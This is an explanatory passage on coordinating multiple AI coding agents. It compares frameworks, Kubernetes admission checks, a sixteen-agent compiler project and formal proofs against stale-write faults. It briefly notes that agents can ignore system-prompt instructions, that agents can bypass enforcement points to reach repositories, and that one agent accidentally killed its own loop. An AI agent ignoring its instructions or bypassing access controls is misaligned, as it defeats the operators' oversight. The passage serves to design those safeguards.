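Other agent frameworks differ mainly in how much their agents share during a job. Microsoft's Agent Framework, which succeeded AutoGen, also runs workflows in super-steps and can save a checkpoint after each, so it recovers much as LangGraph does. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, one agent can hand the conversation to another. Only one of them is active at a time, which prevents races between them but not with agents in another run. Google's Agent Development Kit can run agents in parallel on a common session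 state. Google recommends that each agent write to its own key, which prevents lost updates, although agents can still read stale values.

In Claude Code's agent teams, several agents work on the same project and coordinate through a shared task list and messages to each other. According to Lyu and colleagues, the system prompts the agents to work on separate sets of files. An agent can ignore that instruction, and the faulty canary in CoAgent's test would have occurred even if every agent had followed it.

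All of these frameworks can call outside tools, so a company can put an enforcement point behind any of them. The company's guarantees depend less on which framework it chooses than on whether agents can bypass that point to reach the repository or the cluster.

### Kubernetes as an enforcement point

Kubernetes, the most widely used software for running clusters, already works as an enforcement point. It keeps a description of every service, such as which version should run and how many copies, and other programs adjust the machines until they match. Changes to these descriptions go through one program, the API server, which handles a request in four steps:

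1. It identifies the caller. Each agent can have its own service account.
2. It checks whether the access rules allow that account to perform this action on this kind of object.
3. It runs admission checks, which can refuse the request. A company can add its own, for example to block any version that has not passed its tests.
4. It compares versions. If the caller states which version of the object it read and the object has since changed, the server refuses the change.

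The last step is the same optimistic validation that the shop's release service uses, but callers can leave the version out. Many everyday commands do this and send only the fields to change, so a later command can overwrite an earlier one. Kubernetes can also record which program manages each field and report a conflict when another program tries to change it, but the second program can force the change.

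The version check also covers only the object that the caller is writing. In the canary case, one agent read the version of the geo service and created a new object with the same faulty version. Kubernetes accepted the new object because nobody else had changed it. An admission check that required the canary to match geo would have passed too, because geo was still faulty. The mismatch arose only when the other agent repaired geo. A check at that point could have detected it, but refusing the repair would have left both services faulty. The shop would need a program that updates the canary or alerts someone.

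Access rules are also fairly coarse. An agent allowed to update the checkout service can usually change any of its settings, unless an admission check compares the old and new descriptions and rejects some changes. Kubernetes keeps earlier revisions of a service's description and can restore one, but this does not recover orders that failed under a faulty version or reverse what that version wrote to a database.

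### Sixteen agents and a folder of claims

A protocol can also be much simpler than any of these frameworks. In early 2026, sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language, as Anthropic's Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. They worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000 lines of code can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. There was no orchestrator, and the agents did not message each other. They coordinated through a shared Git repository:

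1. Each agent works on its own copy of the repository in a separate container.
2. To claim a task, it adds a text file named after the task to a folder called current_tasks.
3. If another agent has already claimed that task, Git prevents the second claim from going through, and the agent has to choose another task.
4. When the agent has finished, it fetches the others' changes, merges them with its own, uploads the result and deletes its claim.
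5. A new session starts in a fresh container and picks the next task.

This prevented two agents from holding a claim to the same named task, and separate copies kept their unfinished work apart. It worked well while the compiler was failing many independent tests, since each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was effectively one large task, so all the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Git can require an agent to merge before uploading, but it cannot ensure that the merged code keeps everyone's work.

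Carlini solved this by changing the tests and leaving the locks as they were. A new test program compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' own compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve one of the selected files. Different agents therefore found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and these needed a further search.

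Late in the project, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic tests to prevent this. The agents also tended to write functions that already existed, and one agent had the job of merging the duplicates. Claiming a task did not help with either problem, because a claim covers the task's name, not the code the task affects.

The project had one owner, and the agents ran in containers with Claude Code's permission prompts switched off. That was reasonable for an experiment without internet access, but Ines and Viktor would need more safeguards. The repository should reject changes from agents without a valid claim, and each agent should have its own key. Claims should also expire, because an agent that stops unexpectedly could leave one behind and block a task until somebody removes it. One agent in the experiment accidentally stopped its own loop by ending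 all programs of a certain type.

### Faults in released software

Khan, who also built S-Bus, looked for coordination faults in released software and then proved that certain designs rule them out. Khan's study defines four main faults:

| Fault | How it could look in the shop |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | Ines's agent saves code based on a library that Viktor's agent changed while it was writing |
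| Causal cascade | An agent's report remains in use after the system has withdrawn the data behind it |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent requests a database and then a service that uses it, but the service starts first |
| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool that somebody removes before the call |

The clearest real case comes from deer-flow, a ByteDance agent application that runs on LangGraph. Users could see a to-do list during a run, but it vanished when the run ended. A later node had returned an empty value for the list, and LangGraph's default rule overwrote the existing items with that value. Khan reproduced the fault with two to-do items and showed that both survived once the list had a reducer. But in deer-flow itself, the reducer clashed with another component that declared the same list with a different type, so the two declarations had to match before the reducer could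 work.

This case is weaker evidence about concurrency than the study's title suggests. The node that erased the list ran after the list had been written, so it would have erased the list even if the nodes had run one at a time. The fault was a bad merging rule, like the hidden test setup in the Django job.

Khan also found an ordering fault in LangGraph's ToolNode, the component that carries out a model's tool calls. If a model requests several calls in one turn, ToolNode runs them at the same time, and their effects occur in the order the calls finish. In a test with five dependent steps, one run directed customers to a database that did not exist yet. GPT-4o mini requested several calls at once in all 30 of its turns, and the effects came out of order in 22. Claude Haiku 4.5 always requested one call at a time and so avoided the fault. The tools and their delays were simulated, so these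 rates are weak evidence of how often the fault occurs in real systems.

The fault is hard to notice because ToolNode lists the results in the conversation in the order of the requests, even if the effects happened in a different order. When Khan made ToolNode finish each call before starting the next, none of the 33 turns with several calls went wrong, compared with 24 before.

AutoGen agents each keep their own state and communicate through messages, so one agent cannot overwrite another's state through the built-in channels. However, Khan cites a reported fault in how AutoGen saves progress. It records a finished agent's output and queues the next agent in separate steps, so if the program stops between the two, the output is saved but no agent continues the work.

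The protection also ends when developers give AutoGen's agents a shared workspace. Khan found stale reads in 90 of 100 such sessions and in none of 500 sessions without shared state. Not all stale reads affected the agents' decisions. In another test, Khan replaced the outdated value with the current one, which changed a reviewing agent's decision in all 43 cases, a repairing agent's in 18 of 33, and a writing agent's in none of 100.

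Khan also ran the detector on 600 of the failure records behind the estimate that miscoordination causes about a third of multi-agent failures, and it found no stale generation. Few of those systems had agents that read and wrote shared data, so the result does not show that systems with shared data are safe. But it is further evidence against relabelling those failures as concurrency failures.

### What Khan verified by machine

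Khan first described agents, shared data and the four faults in TLA+, a language for specifying systems. A model checker then found a short sequence of events that produces each fault. For the proofs, Khan used Verus, a tool that checks mathematical claims about programs written in the language Rust. It confirmed 274 separate proof steps, which establish the following:

- **Detection:** for three of the faults, the detector reports a fault exactly when the formal definition applies. For causal cascades in ordinary logs, it may also raise false alarms.
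- **Prevention:** a store that uses locks and one that validates every task cannot produce stale generation. A third, which skips validation for tasks that write nothing, is safe only if every task writes something.
- **Reducers:** a reducer that only appends never loses an update.
- **The other faults:** further programs prevent causal cascades, reordering and phantom tools.

The proofs assume that Verus is correct and that the ordinary locks inside the Rust programs work, but not that an AI model always gives the same answer to the same input. They cover only what passes through Khan's programs. Khan verified a simplified model of LangGraph's merging rule, not LangGraph itself, so a company that installs LangGraph does not get these guarantees.

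In a live test with three models, one agent made a plan, another acted on it, and a supervisor could withdraw it. In all 120 sessions where the supervisor withdrew the plan, an unprotected system kept the plan's result and Khan's program removed it. Because the program is designed to remove such results, this mainly confirms that it works as intended. In Khan's other tests, preventing stale generation added an acceptable number of tokens. Validation added about 8% on one kind of task, while locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

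### What each system provides

The table compares four quite different starting points. "Promised" means that the system provides the property itself, and "developer" that it offers a way to build it:

| | LangGraph | Temporal | Kubernetes | C-compiler project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash recovery | Promised with a checkpointer; the interrupted node runs again | Promised; an interrupted activity may run twice | Promised for stored descriptions, absent for an agent's own work | Promised for uploaded code, absent for unfinished work |
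| Conflict detection | Promised for two writes to one field in a super-step, absent for outside systems | Absent for outside systems | Promised if the caller states the version it read | Promised for claims to the same task and edits to the same lines |
| Isolation | Promised for state within a super-step, developer for outside systems | Promised for a workflow's own data, developer for outside systems | Absent for tasks that involve several objects | Promised until agents merge their copies |
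| Undo | Developer | Developer | Promised for a service's description, developer for the rest | Promised for code, through Git's history |
| Identity per agent | Developer | Developer | Promised if each agent has its own account | Absent |
| Permission checks | Developer; a job can pause for a person's approval | Developer | Promised | Absent |
| Audit trail | Promised for saved states, developer for who authorised what | Promised for a workflow's steps, developer for who authorised them | Promised once an administrator switches it on | Promised for code changes |

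LangGraph and Temporal are strongest on crash recovery, and Kubernetes is strongest on identity and permissions, so they complement each other. None of the four detects an outdated read across several systems, such as a release that relies on an old version of a library in the repository. None of their audit trails is protected against tampering by the shop's own administrators. For that, the shop would have to add something like a hash tree and have outsiders keep its root.

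### The three hooks that CoAgent needs

CoAgent, which notifies agents of conflicting changes so that they can repair their own work, is one way to fill the gap in conflict detection. It runs as a layer between an existing framework and the shared systems. Lyu and colleagues require three hooks from the framework:

- **Tool registration:** CoAgent must be able to replace the agents' tools with its own versions, which declare what they read and write.
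- **A hook before commit:** it must be able to stop an agent from finishing while notifications are still waiting.
- **A channel between agents:** an agent that lacks a suitable tool must be able to ask the ToolSmith for one.

CoAgent can attach notifications to the results of tool calls, so it needs no separate channel for them. Lyu and colleagues write that all three hooks are standard in LangGraph, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Claude Code.

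That makes it possible to install CoAgent, but the hooks alone do not make it reliable. Registering a new tool leaves the old ones in place, so the developer must also remove the unrestricted command line that coding agents usually have. The developer must also decide what counts as a commit. In LangGraph, a node can finish long before the agent's task does, and a hook in the wrong place would let an agent commit before it has learned of a conflict.

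### The shop's release on LangGraph

The shop could begin without CoAgent, because releases are infrequent and an agent can afford to prepare one again. Each team would run its own LangGraph job with five nodes: read, prepare, test, approve and release. The release node would not change anything itself. It would send a request like this one to the release service:

```
publish:   checkout 5.3
token:     Ines, through her release agent
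based on:  deploy.yaml version 41
           database library version 3
key:       7f3a-release
```

The release service handles one request at a time:

1. It checks that the token allows this agent to publish checkout for Ines.
2. If it has already completed a request with this key, it returns the earlier result and stops.
3. It compares the listed versions with the current ones and refuses the request if any has changed.
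4. It checks that the head of engineering approved this exact version and that the refund check passed.
5. It records what it is about to do, writes the new deploy.yaml and updates the cluster.
6. It adds the outcome to the audit log and replies.

Suppose both agents have read version 41 of deploy.yaml. Ines's request arrives first and creates version 42. The service refuses Viktor's request because it was based on version 41, and an edge in his team's graph sends his agent back to the read node. The agent reads version 42, adds the new library and tries again, so the refund correction survives.

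The agent should create the key in the read node. Suppose the program running Ines's job crashes after the service has published the release but before the reply arrives. LangGraph will run the release node again from the beginning. If that node created the key, the second request would have a new one, and the service would treat it as a new request. The job should also use "sync" mode, so that LangGraph saves the checkpoint with the key before the release node starts. When the service refuses a request because of a conflict, the job returns to the read node and correctly gets a new key for the new attempt.

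The release service can crash too, perhaps after writing deploy.yaml but before updating the cluster. The shop could run step 5 as a Temporal workflow, which would continue after a restart. Writing the file and updating the cluster both set fixed values, so the workflow can safely repeat them as long as the service accepts no other release in between.

The list of versions should come from a log of the agent's reads, like the one S-Bus keeps. For the remaining guarantee, the shop needs access rules more than a better framework. Only the release service's account should be able to write to the repository's main branch or change services on the cluster. The agents' accounts should have read-only access to both.
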